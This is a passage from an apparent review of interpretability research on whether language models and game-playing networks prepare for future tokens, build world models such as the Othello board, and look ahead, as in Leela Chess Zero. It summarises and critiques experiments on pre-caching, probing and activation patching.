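*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence, from larger models, on the related question of how much worse a model performs when it uses the same hidden state for the next token and for later ones. Monea and colleagues start from the same double sum, call its diagonal part the prediction gradient and its off-diagonal part the state gradient, and propose that the two compete.

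The test inserts a dummy token after every real one, and the model predicts the next real token from the dummy token's position. Later positions can read the hidden states of real tokens from anywhere earlier in the document, but those of dummy tokens only from the last 64 positions. The real tokens' positions can then specialise in storing information for later use, and the dummy tokens' positions in prediction. Unlike myopic training, this setup still rewards preparing for later tokens, and it gives that preparation separate positions.

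Monea and colleagues trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters. The separated design had a lower loss at every size, and its advantage grew from 0.042 to 0.068. They expect the advantage to keep growing in larger models.

But the dummy tokens also give the model up to twice as much computation, and one of the paper's controls allows for this. The control has the same extra computation, but later positions read mainly from the dummy tokens, so the same hidden states are again used both to predict the next token and to provide information for later ones. The control's advantage over a standard transformer rose from 0.021 at the smallest size to 0.048 at the largest. Subtracting it from the full advantage leaves a benefit of 0.019 to 0.021 from separating the two uses at every size, so the growth with scale seems to come almost entirely from the extra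 computation.

*Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) avoids the extra computation by splitting a transformer into two smaller ones with separate weights, one for storing material and one for predicting. With the same computation per token, the most direct version of this split had a loss of 2.838, compared with 2.865 for a standard transformer. This 0.027 difference is again close to the local bonus that Wu and colleagues measured in GPT-2. The agreement may be partly luck, because the three experiments have different designs, the GPT-2 experiment used different training text from the other two, and Kim's split model has an additional table of word vectors. But all three suggest that preparing for later tokens in the same hidden state reduces a model's next-token accuracy very little.

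This is compatible with a myopia gap that grows with model size. The gap reflects the net benefit of preparation, and larger models may gain more from preparing without giving up more to do it.

*LightMTP* measures the tradeoff between predicting the next token and predicting later ones as the increase in next-token loss divided by the gain in accuracy on later tokens. This ratio rises when training also rewards predicting more distant tokens. At the scale tested, training the model to look further ahead eventually made next-token prediction worse. The ratio was much lower when the additional training signal went to an intermediate layer instead of the last one, which makes sense if the last layer needs most of its capacity to predict the next token.

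### Three ways for a feature to arise

The myopia gap is one number for a whole model, so it can't show which features come from pre-caching. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, divide the training signal more finely. They pick one hidden state, at a particular layer and position, and sort the gradient by the route it takes:

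- The direct part comes from the guess at that position and passes through that hidden state.
- The pre-cached part comes from guesses at later positions and also passes through it.
- The shared part doesn't pass through it at all.

The shared part can still affect the hidden state, because the model uses the same weights at every position. If knowing whether the text is inside a quotation helps predict the next token at some positions, training will develop weights that compute this, and the model will also compute it at positions where it doesn't help. Later positions can use the result, even though their losses never rewarded computing it at the earlier ones. Wu and colleagues would count this as breadcrumbs, since a myopic model could also learn it.

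The three parts add up exactly to the full gradient. To separate them, Rofin and colleagues block the gradient at the chosen hidden state and compare the result with the unblocked gradient. To estimate how much each part contributed to a particular feature, they train a model, fit a probe for the feature, and repeat the training run with the same data in the same order. At each step of the second run, they calculate how far each part of the gradient moves the feature towards its final form.

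Two small tasks show when the pre-cached part is essential. In the first, the model reads ten random tokens and must produce the most frequent one. Ordinary and myopic models both solve it, because a single attention step can count the tokens. In the second, the model must produce the token that most often followed the letter A. A two-layer model can do this by first recording, at each position, whether the previous token was A, and then collecting the tokens at the marked positions. The record doesn't help the model predict the next token when it is made, because that token is random. In the second task, ordinary models got the first answer right 99% of the time and myopic models 76%.

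Pre-caching therefore matters most when one attention step depends on the result of another. This might help explain why the gap grows in larger models, which have more layers in which to chain such steps, but nobody has tested that explanation.

Rofin and colleagues apply the same method to a network trained on the board game Othello and to a small language model. The language model has four layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. After 1,000 training steps, the myopic version had a loss of 3.29 and the ordinary version 2.53, averaged over ten runs each.

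Syntax didn't account for the difference. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about as well on the myopic models as on the ordinary ones, and in the ordinary models the direct part of the gradient contributed more to these features than the pre-cached part. This is plausible because a word's grammatical role is very useful for predicting the next word. The exception was a feature for a token's position in the story, which the models had to infer from the content because they saw only 64-token excerpts. In the middle layers, the pre-cached part contributed more to this feature than the direct part did, and its contribution began only partway through training.

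Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text generation requires pre-caching. But their evidence is the higher loss, which can have many causes besides incoherence.

### Why one gap is 0.12 and the other 0.76

The TinyStories gap of 0.76 is more than six times the GPT-2 gap. With a gap that size, the myopic model typically gives the right token less than half the probability that the ordinary model does. If both numbers measured the same thing, pre-caching would matter little in the GPT-2 experiment but be indispensable in the TinyStories one. The smaller model would also depend on it far more, contrary to the trend in the Pythia results.

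| | GPT-2 experiment | TinyStories experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia gap | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Width of the hidden state | 768 | 128 |
| Text | Web passages | Generated children's stories |
| Training sequences | 4.6 million | About 1 million, with repeats |
| Do later losses train the key and value weights? | Yes | No |

The last row is probably the most important. For attention to read from a position, one set of weights first turns the hidden state there into a key, which determines which later positions attend to it, and another turns it into a value, which is the content they receive. Wu and colleagues treat both sets of weights as belonging to the later position that does the reading. Their myopic training therefore stops a later loss from changing the earlier hidden state, but still lets that loss improve the keys and values computed from that state.

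Rofin and colleagues block the gradient from later positions before it reaches the key and value weights, so those weights learn only from cases in which a position attends to itself. Nothing trains the model to make keys that help later positions find relevant information, or values that contain what those positions need. Their myopic model therefore loses both pre-caching and much of the training that teaches an ordinary model to use information from earlier positions.

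Both choices are defensible. If making a useful key counts as preparation, the stricter version is right to remove the reward for it. But the question here is whether models compute things before they need them, and the GPT-2 experiment seems the better guide to that because its myopic model can use anything in the earlier hidden states. Its training removes only the incentive to put extra information there.

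The other differences make it hard to say how much of the 0.76 comes from this choice. The training on TinyStories was short, so the myopic model may have done worse partly because it was learning more slowly, whereas the myopia gap is supposed to compare the best models of each kind. The two experiments also divide text into different tokens, so a loss of 0.1 per token is not quite comparable between them. Training the same model on the same text with both kinds of block would resolve most of this uncertainty and would not take much compute.

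### Are the readable tokens pre-cached?

Neither gap shows whether pre-caching is why hidden states contain information about later tokens, which is the question the probing studies raised. Rofin and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. They couldn't repeat its training, so they looked for signs of pre-caching in the finished model.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state down into a small number of active features from a large dictionary, in this case about 16,000 features at layer 15. For each feature, they found texts in which it was especially active, set it to zero at the token where it was strongest, and measured how much the model's predictions changed over roughly the next ten tokens. They then calculated a ratio:

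Q = total change in the predictions of later tokens / change in the prediction of the next token

The higher a feature's Q, the more it matters for later tokens relative to the next one. A feature for class and method definitions in code had the highest Q, about 13,700. A feature for the article "An" had a Q of 0.011, so almost all its effect was on the next token. Features related to code and text structure were common at both extremes.

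Next, they trained linear maps to predict later tokens from the same hidden states, much like the linear probes in *Future Lens*. They checked which features had directions close to those the maps relied on most. If pre-caching explained why later tokens are readable, the maps should have relied most on high-Q features. But the correlation between a feature's Q and the maps' reliance on it was negative at every distance they tried, up to five tokens ahead. The maps relied more on features that mattered for the next token.

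Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It supports a limited version of that claim, that most of what a linear probe reads about the next few tokens in Gemma comes from features that also help predict the immediate next token. This fits the small gap in GPT-2 and the results on the choice between "a" and "an".

However, Q describes how the finished model uses a feature, which may differ from why training produced it. A feature could have developed because later positions needed it, and the model could then have learned to use it for the next token too. Such a feature would have a low Q even though it began as pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio applies only to the region around the final model. This matters because the balance between direct and pre-cached influence changed during training in their TinyStories results. The derivation of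 Q also assumes a model that fits its data perfectly and small changes to the hidden state, whereas the experiment removes each feature where it is strongest.

The result is also an average over about 14,500 features, so it could hide planning by a small number of them. For example, a few features that hold a planned rhyme word would barely affect the correlation, and the measurement would miss their effect on the rhyme if it came more than about ten tokens later.

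Much of what a model pre-caches may have nothing to do with which tokens come later. For example, one half of Kim's split transformer specialises in storing material, and some attention heads in that half mainly record which token came just before each position. If "Madison Square" appears early in a text, the position of "Square" stores that it follows "Madison". When "Madison" appears again, the predicting half can look for a position with that record, find "Square" and predict it. Disabling the three strongest recording heads raised the loss by 0.095 to 0.202 on tokens that the model could have copied this way, compared with at most 0.020 for other heads.

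The stored information contains very little about what comes next. Probes on the final layer of the storing half predicted the next token about as badly as a bigram model, with losses of around 5, compared with about 3.6 for the predicting half. So the storing half prepares for later predictions by keeping a record of the past. A linear map trained to predict future tokens would gain little from this record, and the features that hold it would appear in the Gemma experiment as pre-cached features that contribute nothing to lookahead.

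In an ordinary transformer, some of this record might still be breadcrumbs, because the previous token often helps predict the next one too. The task with the letter A rules this out, since the next token there is random and the record has no immediate use. Language probably contains a mixture of the two.

So the Gemma result is better evidence about lookahead than about pre-caching. Models may prepare a good deal for later tokens without representing what those tokens will be. A more direct test would train one model normally and another myopically on the same text, then run the same future-token probes on both. If later tokens were just as readable in the myopic model, pre-caching could not explain why. Rofin and colleagues made this comparison for grammatical features and found little difference, but they didn't report it for the tokens themselves.

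## What do Othello-playing networks show about world models?

A language model can prepare for later text by keeping track of the situation the text describes. If a story puts the keys in a drawer, that fact may not help the model predict the next fifty words but may be essential for predicting the word after them. Researchers use the term world model for an internal representation of the state of whatever produces the data. World models are hard to test for in ordinary text, because nobody can write down the full state of the world a novel describes. In a board game, the state is the position on the board, and a short program can compute it from the list of moves.

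Most of this research uses Othello. Black and white take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. All the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows directly which squares are full, but working out the colours takes further calculation because a disc can change colour many times in a game.

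### Recovering the board from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in games of Othello. Each of the 60 squares that start empty had its own token. The tokens did not indicate that C4 is next to B4, or that there was a board. The researchers trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and another on four-fifths of about 140,000 championship games, keeping the rest for validation.

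On new games, the synthetic model's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time and the championship model's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that the model hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the best layer of the synthetic model, compared with about 25% on the untrained network.

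The untrained network is a useful control because its hidden states still contain some information about the moves, and the same probe could not recover the board from it. But these probes were nonlinear, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the objection that the probes may have computed the board themselves.

### Editing the board

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model uses its representation of the board. They took a partial game, picked one square, and adjusted the hidden state at the last move in small steps until the probe predicted a different colour there. They repeated the edit after each later layer because the model otherwise tended to restore the original colour from unedited information.

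If the edited board had, say, eight legal moves, they compared these with the model's eight most probable moves. They counted the illegal moves that the model included and the legal ones that it left out:

| Edited board | Errors per case without the edit | Errors per case with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| A legal game could reach it | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| No legal game could reach it | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The error figures are average counts per case rather than percentages. Each wrong move on the model's list takes the place of a right one and so counts as two errors, which means that 0.12 errors per case is about six wrong moves in a hundred positions.

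The impossible boards are the stronger test because the model can't have memorised which moves are legal on a board that never occurs. Its later layers must therefore apply something close to the rules of Othello to whatever board the hidden state represents.

### "Mine" and "yours"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had done poorly because of the labels. They used the same synthetic model but labelled each square as empty, "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe then classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% when the labels were black and white.

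To get from "mine" to "black", a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is mine and black is about to move, or if it is yours and white is about to move. Neither fact helps by itself, and a linear probe can't combine them this way because it only computes a weighted sum. It can still identify empty squares, which make up about 53% of the total. If it identified all of them and got the colour of the remaining squares right half the time, its accuracy would be about 76%, very close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured.

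The recoding largely answers the objection that the probe computed the board, because a linear probe can compute very little. It also suits the game, since the rules are the same for both players and a model that represents discs as mine or yours needs only one version of them. Editing becomes much simpler too. Adding a single vector at each layer changed a disc's owner, with an average of 0.10 errors per case. The result is also a reason to be cautious about failed probes, since for about a year the best evidence suggested that the board had no simple linear form, only because researchers had probed for the wrong description of it.

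Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, rechecked these results against a kind of baseline that many studies of future tokens lack. His baseline knows which player placed each disc but ignores every later change of colour. When squares are classified by black and white, the baseline gets 80% right and the linear probe gets 74% in his comparison, so that probe provides no evidence that the network computes the board. When they are classified by mine and yours, the baseline gets 81% and the linear probe 99%. The probe's extra accuracy must come from the changes of colour, which are the hard part of tracking an Othello board.

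Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so the model can't update the board after every move as a person would. It has to work out much of the board in parallel. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. They also found a direction that marks the discs turned over by the latest move. When they subtracted it for one of those discs, the model's predictions better fit a board on which that disc had not changed colour, and errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49 per case.

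*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as first updating its board and then using it to find the legal moves. This seems too simple for the second half of the game. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer of the model than the full, correct board. By then few squares are empty and most of them are likely to be legal moves, so cruder rules may be enough. Editing the board still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors per case compared with 1.99 without the edit. The model therefore seems to have more than one way to find the legal moves, and the board contributes even when a shortcut is available.

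### Seven models and two moves

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They trained each one from scratch and also from weights pretrained on language. They also asked the models for two moves at a time. The table gives the range of error rates across all the models.

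| Training games | One move | Two moves |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million synthetic | under 0.1% | 2.8–6.2% |
| 200,000 synthetic | 13.6–45.0% | 42.3–79.7% |
| All championship games | 3.3–13.7% | 21.9–37.2% |

So the ability to learn legal moves isn't limited to one small network, but it requires training on many games. Pretraining on language usually made the results worse.

Making a legal second move doesn't require a plan, although Yuan and Søgaard present the two-move test as a way to examine longer-term planning. Once the model has read its own first move, it faces the same task as before on a new board. A model that makes an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time should therefore fail the two-move test less than 0.2% of the time, but the measured error rates are far higher. They also fit poorly with a test by Vafa, Chen and others, described below, in which the original synthetic Othello-GPT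 wrote whole games with almost no illegal moves. The two studies may have produced the second move in different ways. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the two-move figures are weak evidence for or against planning.

Yuan and Søgaard also compared the hidden states of different models. They found that a linear map, even one learned without matched examples, could bring the states into close agreement, and they regard this as more direct evidence of a world model than the earlier probes. However, they used the last hidden layer before the output, and models that predict the same legal moves would probably have similar states there whether or not they represented the whole board. The editing experiments seem more convincing because they directly test the model's representation of the board.

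### Do two routes to the same board lead to the same predictions?

A high rate of legal moves is also weaker evidence of a world model than it appears, because a program can make mostly legal moves without representing the board at all. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a game like Connect Four with seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that always gives every column a probability of one seventh makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

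Two different boards can allow the same next moves and differ only in which moves become legal later. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about systems with a finite number of states, guarantees that for any two truly different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other. That sequence may be long, so Vafa and colleagues test longer continuations in two ways. The compression test takes two lists of moves that lead to the same board and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two different boards and checks whether the model accepts continuations that are legal on only one of them for that board and rejects them for the other.

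They also let the models write games while replacing some of their moves with other legal moves chosen at random. They called these replacements detours. The figures below are all proportions, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Othello-GPT version | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Legal games, no detours | Legal games, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
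| Synthetic | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The championship model did very badly, but the synthetic model was close to perfect. Nanda and colleagues worked with the synthetic model, so this paper does little to undermine their results, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that Othello-GPT's world model is fragile in general.

The compression test is also rather strict for the championship model. It counts a move as rejected if the model gives it a probability of 1% or less, and a good predictor of expert play should give many legal but terrible moves less than that. The order of the moves may also reveal something about the players' style, which would justify different predictions from the same board. Neither point explains the detour results. A model that tracked the board reliably would keep making legal moves after an unexpected one, and the championship model mostly didn't.

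It isn't clear whether the championship model needed more games or more varied ones. It had fewer than 1% as many games as the synthetic model, and Yuan and Søgaard found that models do badly with only 200,000 synthetic games. But experts avoid most of the positions that random play reaches, so even a large collection of expert games might teach a model little about those positions.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem in a model trained on taxi directions in Manhattan. A linear probe could read the current intersection from the model's hidden states 91% of the time. But when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination, the model passed the compression test only 10% of the time.

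### Boards with the same legal moves

A second challenge does concern models trained on 20 million games. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what these models carry over to a new task. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the model further on 100 labelled examples. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels and checked how each resulting model labelled the remaining positions. If the models generalised according to the board, each should give the same label to any two move sequences that lead to the same board, and the labels of different boards should be unrelated.

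The transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as a network with no Othello training. It scored 0.63 for separating different boards when their legal moves differed, but only 0.46 when their legal moves were the same. The other four architectures in the study showed the same pattern. The models tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves.

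In a related test, Vafa and colleagues trained a model to write out the full board. Even when the model got the board wrong, the board it wrote often allowed the same legal moves as the real one. They conclude that models often recover only enough of the board to find the legal next moves.

This result is compatible with linear probes that read 99.6% of squares correctly, because the two methods measure different things. The probes show that the board is present in the network, while the labelling test shows which differences a model relies on when it has only 100 arbitrarily labelled examples. A network could contain the whole board and still generalise mainly by legal moves, because its last layers have to emphasise those moves to produce the output.

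Another result from the same paper supports this reading. Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict which colour had more discs, which depends on the whole board. The transformer already trained on Othello reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one without that training. When the task was to predict whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board, the accuracies were 97% and 86%. So the models had learned a good deal about the board beyond the legal moves, even if they didn't rely on it by default.

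### Why a model learns squares it doesn't need yet

In most positions, changing the colour of some discs, perhaps one in a far corner, would leave the set of legal moves unchanged. Rofin and colleagues asked why a network trained only to predict the next move would represent such discs at all. They trained their own Othello model and applied their division of the training signal into direct, pre-cached and shared parts. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each part's contribution to the model's representation of a square. Positive numbers mean that the part helped.

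| Part of the signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.9 to 12.4 | −4.7 to 2.7 |
| Pre-cached | −2.0 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Shared | 4.8 to 12.5 | 2.9 to 9.9 |
| All three | 12.1 to 19.1 | 4.4 to 10.1 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct part gives no reliable signal, as expected. But the other two parts are positive, so the model still learns these squares, though less well. Probes read them less accurately than the relevant squares at every layer, and the difference grew in deeper layers. This would help explain why the models in the 2025 study merged boards with the same legal moves. A model gets the full training signal for what those boards have in common, but only part of it for much of what separates them.

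The shared part seems to matter more than pre-caching here, although their intervals overlap slightly. A corner disc that is irrelevant now will determine which moves are legal at another point in this game or a different one. Most of the apparently useless part of the board representation may therefore be a by-product of computations the model needs at those points.

### States that differ only later

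Othello's rules make the board easy to define, but a reader of ordinary text has to infer the state of the world from incomplete evidence. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of inference with simple random processes. One process repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point has to work out which of the three steps comes next.

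The observer's belief state is the probability of each step, given the digits so far. Bayes' rule updates it after every digit. If b is the current list of probabilities and x is the new digit, then

b′ = b T⁽ˣ⁾ / (b T⁽ˣ⁾ 1)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process produces x and moves from one step to another. Multiplying by 1, a column of ones, adds up the results, and dividing by this total makes the new probabilities sum to one.

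Here is what the rule gives in three situations:

| Digits so far | Chance that the coming step is 0, 1 or random | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The prediction for the next digit is the same in every row, but the observer's beliefs differ. After 0, 1 the observer knows that a random digit comes next and then a 0. After 1, 0 the observer is still unsure where the cycle is. Someone who kept only the next-digit prediction couldn't tell the three situations apart and would predict the digit after next badly.

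A predictor that carries forward only its current state has to preserve these differences, but a transformer doesn't, because later positions can attend to the earlier digits and work out the belief state from them. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a transformer represents the differences before they matter.

Shai and colleagues tested this with a process that produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, and many of them lead to the same next-digit prediction. They trained a transformer on it and fitted a linear map from the hidden states to the belief states. The distances between the recovered states closely matched those between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the differences in next-digit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

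The first figure is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers fitted the map to the belief states. The second is more informative, since it shows that the map recovered more than the next prediction. To get this result, they had to combine the hidden states from all layers, presumably because by the final layer a model can have discarded differences that don't affect its output. Similarly, in Othello-playing networks, squares that don't affect the next move become relatively harder to read in deeper layers.

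### Tracking a state and searching ahead

In a randomly played game of Othello, the board and the player to move determine the probability of every later sequence of moves, and the earlier moves add no further information. A hidden state that represents the board therefore contains information about the move ten turns from now, and a probe with enough computation could recover some of it. This is lookahead in the neutral sense, and the model could have it without ever representing a later move.

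Searching ahead is a different kind of computation from predicting a legal move. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a game as a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal and a rule for how a move changes the board. In these terms, a model needs the current board and the first rule to predict a legal next move. To search, it would have to apply the second rule to several possible moves, compare the resulting boards and use that comparison to choose its move.

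The Othello-GPT experiments show that the model tracks the board, but they don't test whether it searches ahead. Li and colleagues changed the model's representation of the current board and measured its predictions for the next move. The results are strong evidence that the model uses this representation, but they don't meet even the condition for forward planning, which requires an effect at least two tokens later. Training on random games also does little to encourage search, because the legal moves depend only on the current board.

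Experts think ahead, so a model trained to predict their moves in championship games might do better if it searched too. Li and colleagues measured how much editing each square changed the probability of the model's top move. In the model trained on synthetic games, almost all the effect came from the squares that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares mattered as well, which suggests that it had learned something about strategy. But a rule of thumb such as "take the corners" could also make a model respond to more of the board, without any search. To distinguish search from such rules, researchers would need to find representations of moves or boards that have not occurred yet, and show that these affect the model's current move.

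## Do networks learn to look several steps ahead when the task demands it?

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that a chess network represents moves that haven't happened yet, and that these representations affect its current move. They studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a search program that tries out lines of play, but they used only the network, which takes in one board and gives a probability for every legal move in a single pass. A slightly smaller Leela network that plays this way has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far higher than most amateurs.

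The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It has one position for each of the 64 squares, instead of one for each token of text, and attention can run between any two squares. It scores a move using only the final hidden states at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, so those are two obvious places to look for a future move.

### What Leela's training rewards

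Leela learned from games that the engine played against itself, with an earlier network guiding the search. At every turn, the search program explored possible continuations and returned most often to the moves that looked best. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, explain, the network's target for each board is the share of the search's visits that went to each move:

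target for move m = visits to m / visits to all moves

The loss on this target is logarithmic, like a language model's. A second output learns to predict the game's final result, and training involves no human text.

Suppose that sacrificing a knight forces checkmate on the player's next turn. The search looks far enough ahead to find the checkmate, so most of its visits go to the sacrifice. The network has to predict those visits from the board alone, without searching. Leela is also trained to predict, but its targets already contain the results of looking ahead.

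### The move after the reply

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions in which a rule of thumb would fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a much weaker network did not. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict, so that there was only one sensible line to look for. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move.

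For activation patching, the researchers changed one detail of each board, such as the place of a single piece, so that the winning move no longer worked. They chose changes that hardly affected the weaker network's output. Then they patched in the changed board's hidden states, one square at a time.

At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the one where the first move lands, even the most influential in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. In the example, the hidden state at h4 therefore matters a great deal to the knight move, although the rook is still on d4.

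One attention head in layer 12 carries much of this information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Zeroing the single attention weight between those two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves, and seem to help the network compute what the piece could do after the third move. When Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for that piece from attending to the landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles.

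They also trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the hidden states, given the landing square of the first. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. This result is the weakest part of the evidence. The puzzles have forced lines that Leela is known to solve, and a random network is easy to beat because the board and the first move reveal a lot about what follows.

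Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, used a fairer baseline on a very different network. They trained an image generator to take a picture of a chess puzzle and mark the best move on it. Then they probed its internal states for the squares of the opponent's reply and of the player's next move, neither of which it had to draw. The baseline probe got a description of the board and the correct first move. The scores are average precision, in per cent:

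| Probe's input | Opponent's reply | Player's next move |
|---|---|---|
| Board and correct first move | 40.9 | 41.4 |
| Network's internal states | 47.8 | 47.1 |

The network had learned something about later moves, but the baseline achieved most of the same accuracy without that information. A similar baseline for Leela would probably account for much of the 92%. It wouldn't affect the patching results, which show directly that the third move's square influences the first move.

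These results show something close to backward planning, since information about a later move shapes an earlier one. They don't test forward planning, because Leela receives each new board as a separate input, so nothing it computed about the rook move carries over to the turn when it could play that move.

### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's square affected the first move in most types of puzzle, but the size of the effect varied widely between types. A probe for the seventh move performed poorly, but better than one on a random network. The same head in layer 12 was often involved at the longer distances, which suggests that Leela reuses one mechanism instead of learning a separate one for each distance.

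A search also has to compare different lines of play. Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves about equal probability. Patching the square of the follow-up move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. The follow-ups to both moves therefore seem to affect its choice.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found further signs of this in a newer Leela network. They broke its computation into features and listed the 100 that most influenced each of its top two moves. On average, the two lists shared only 7% of their combined features, and less than 2% when the network strongly preferred one move. The network seems to evaluate candidate moves side by side, but this doesn't show that it plays out each move and compares the resulting positions, as a search program would. Cruz says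 his own results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Lookahead also doesn't always decide the output. Sandmann and colleagues read off the move Leela would choose after each layer. They often found the right move in a middle layer and a wrong one at the end, and collected 8,648 puzzles where this happened. Some of the early answers could be lucky guesses, since there were 15 layers to check, but patching and probing gave much the same pattern as in the puzzles Leela solves, so the lookahead still seemed to work. The last layers favoured safer moves, and steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

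When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so the training target does not seem to explain the network's preference for safe moves. That preference presumably lowers the loss in ordinary positions and carries over to rare ones where it is wrong. Even strong evidence of lookahead inside a network therefore does not show how much the network's choices depend on it.

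### Chess from game records

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained the closest chess equivalent of a language model on the written records of 16 million human games. The model read moves such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" one character at a time, and its only training task was to predict the next character. The larger of his two versions, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess engine.

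Like Othello-GPT, this model tracks the board. Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for a network with random weights. When Karvonen deleted a piece from the model's internal representation of the board, the share of its moves that were legal on the altered board rose from 40.5% to 92%. But he tested only for the current position and the players' skill, not for future moves, so there is no result comparable to Leela's.

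Looking ahead also helps the two networks to different degrees because their training targets differ. Leela's target is the move that a search prefers, while Karvonen's model has to predict the move that a particular human made, which may be a blunder. Finding the best continuation helps it only to the extent that the players found it themselves. The model does estimate the players' skill, as a probe could distinguish those rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy.

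Karvonen then added a vector for high skill to the model's internal states. On boards that began with 20 random moves, its win rate against Stockfish rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. He suggests that the random moves had made the model predict the moves of weak players. If so, the model was able to play better than it did, as one would expect when training rewards only accurate prediction rather than strong play.

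Networks that learn from rewards can look much further ahead. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, a wrong push can be impossible to undo. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a representation that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps in advance and helps to cause them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that editing a Sokoban agent's internal plan can make the agent follow a worse plan. Unlike pretraining on text, the agent's training rewarded it for the results of its actions.

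### A star-shaped graph by hand

Leela shows that a transformer can learn to look ahead, but not that it will learn to do so from next-token training on sequences. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task on which such training fails, even though a very simple method solves it.

The task uses a graph shaped like a star, with several arms leading out from a central node. The model reads a shuffled list of the connections, then the start and the goal, and has to write the path between them. Here is a small example with two arms:

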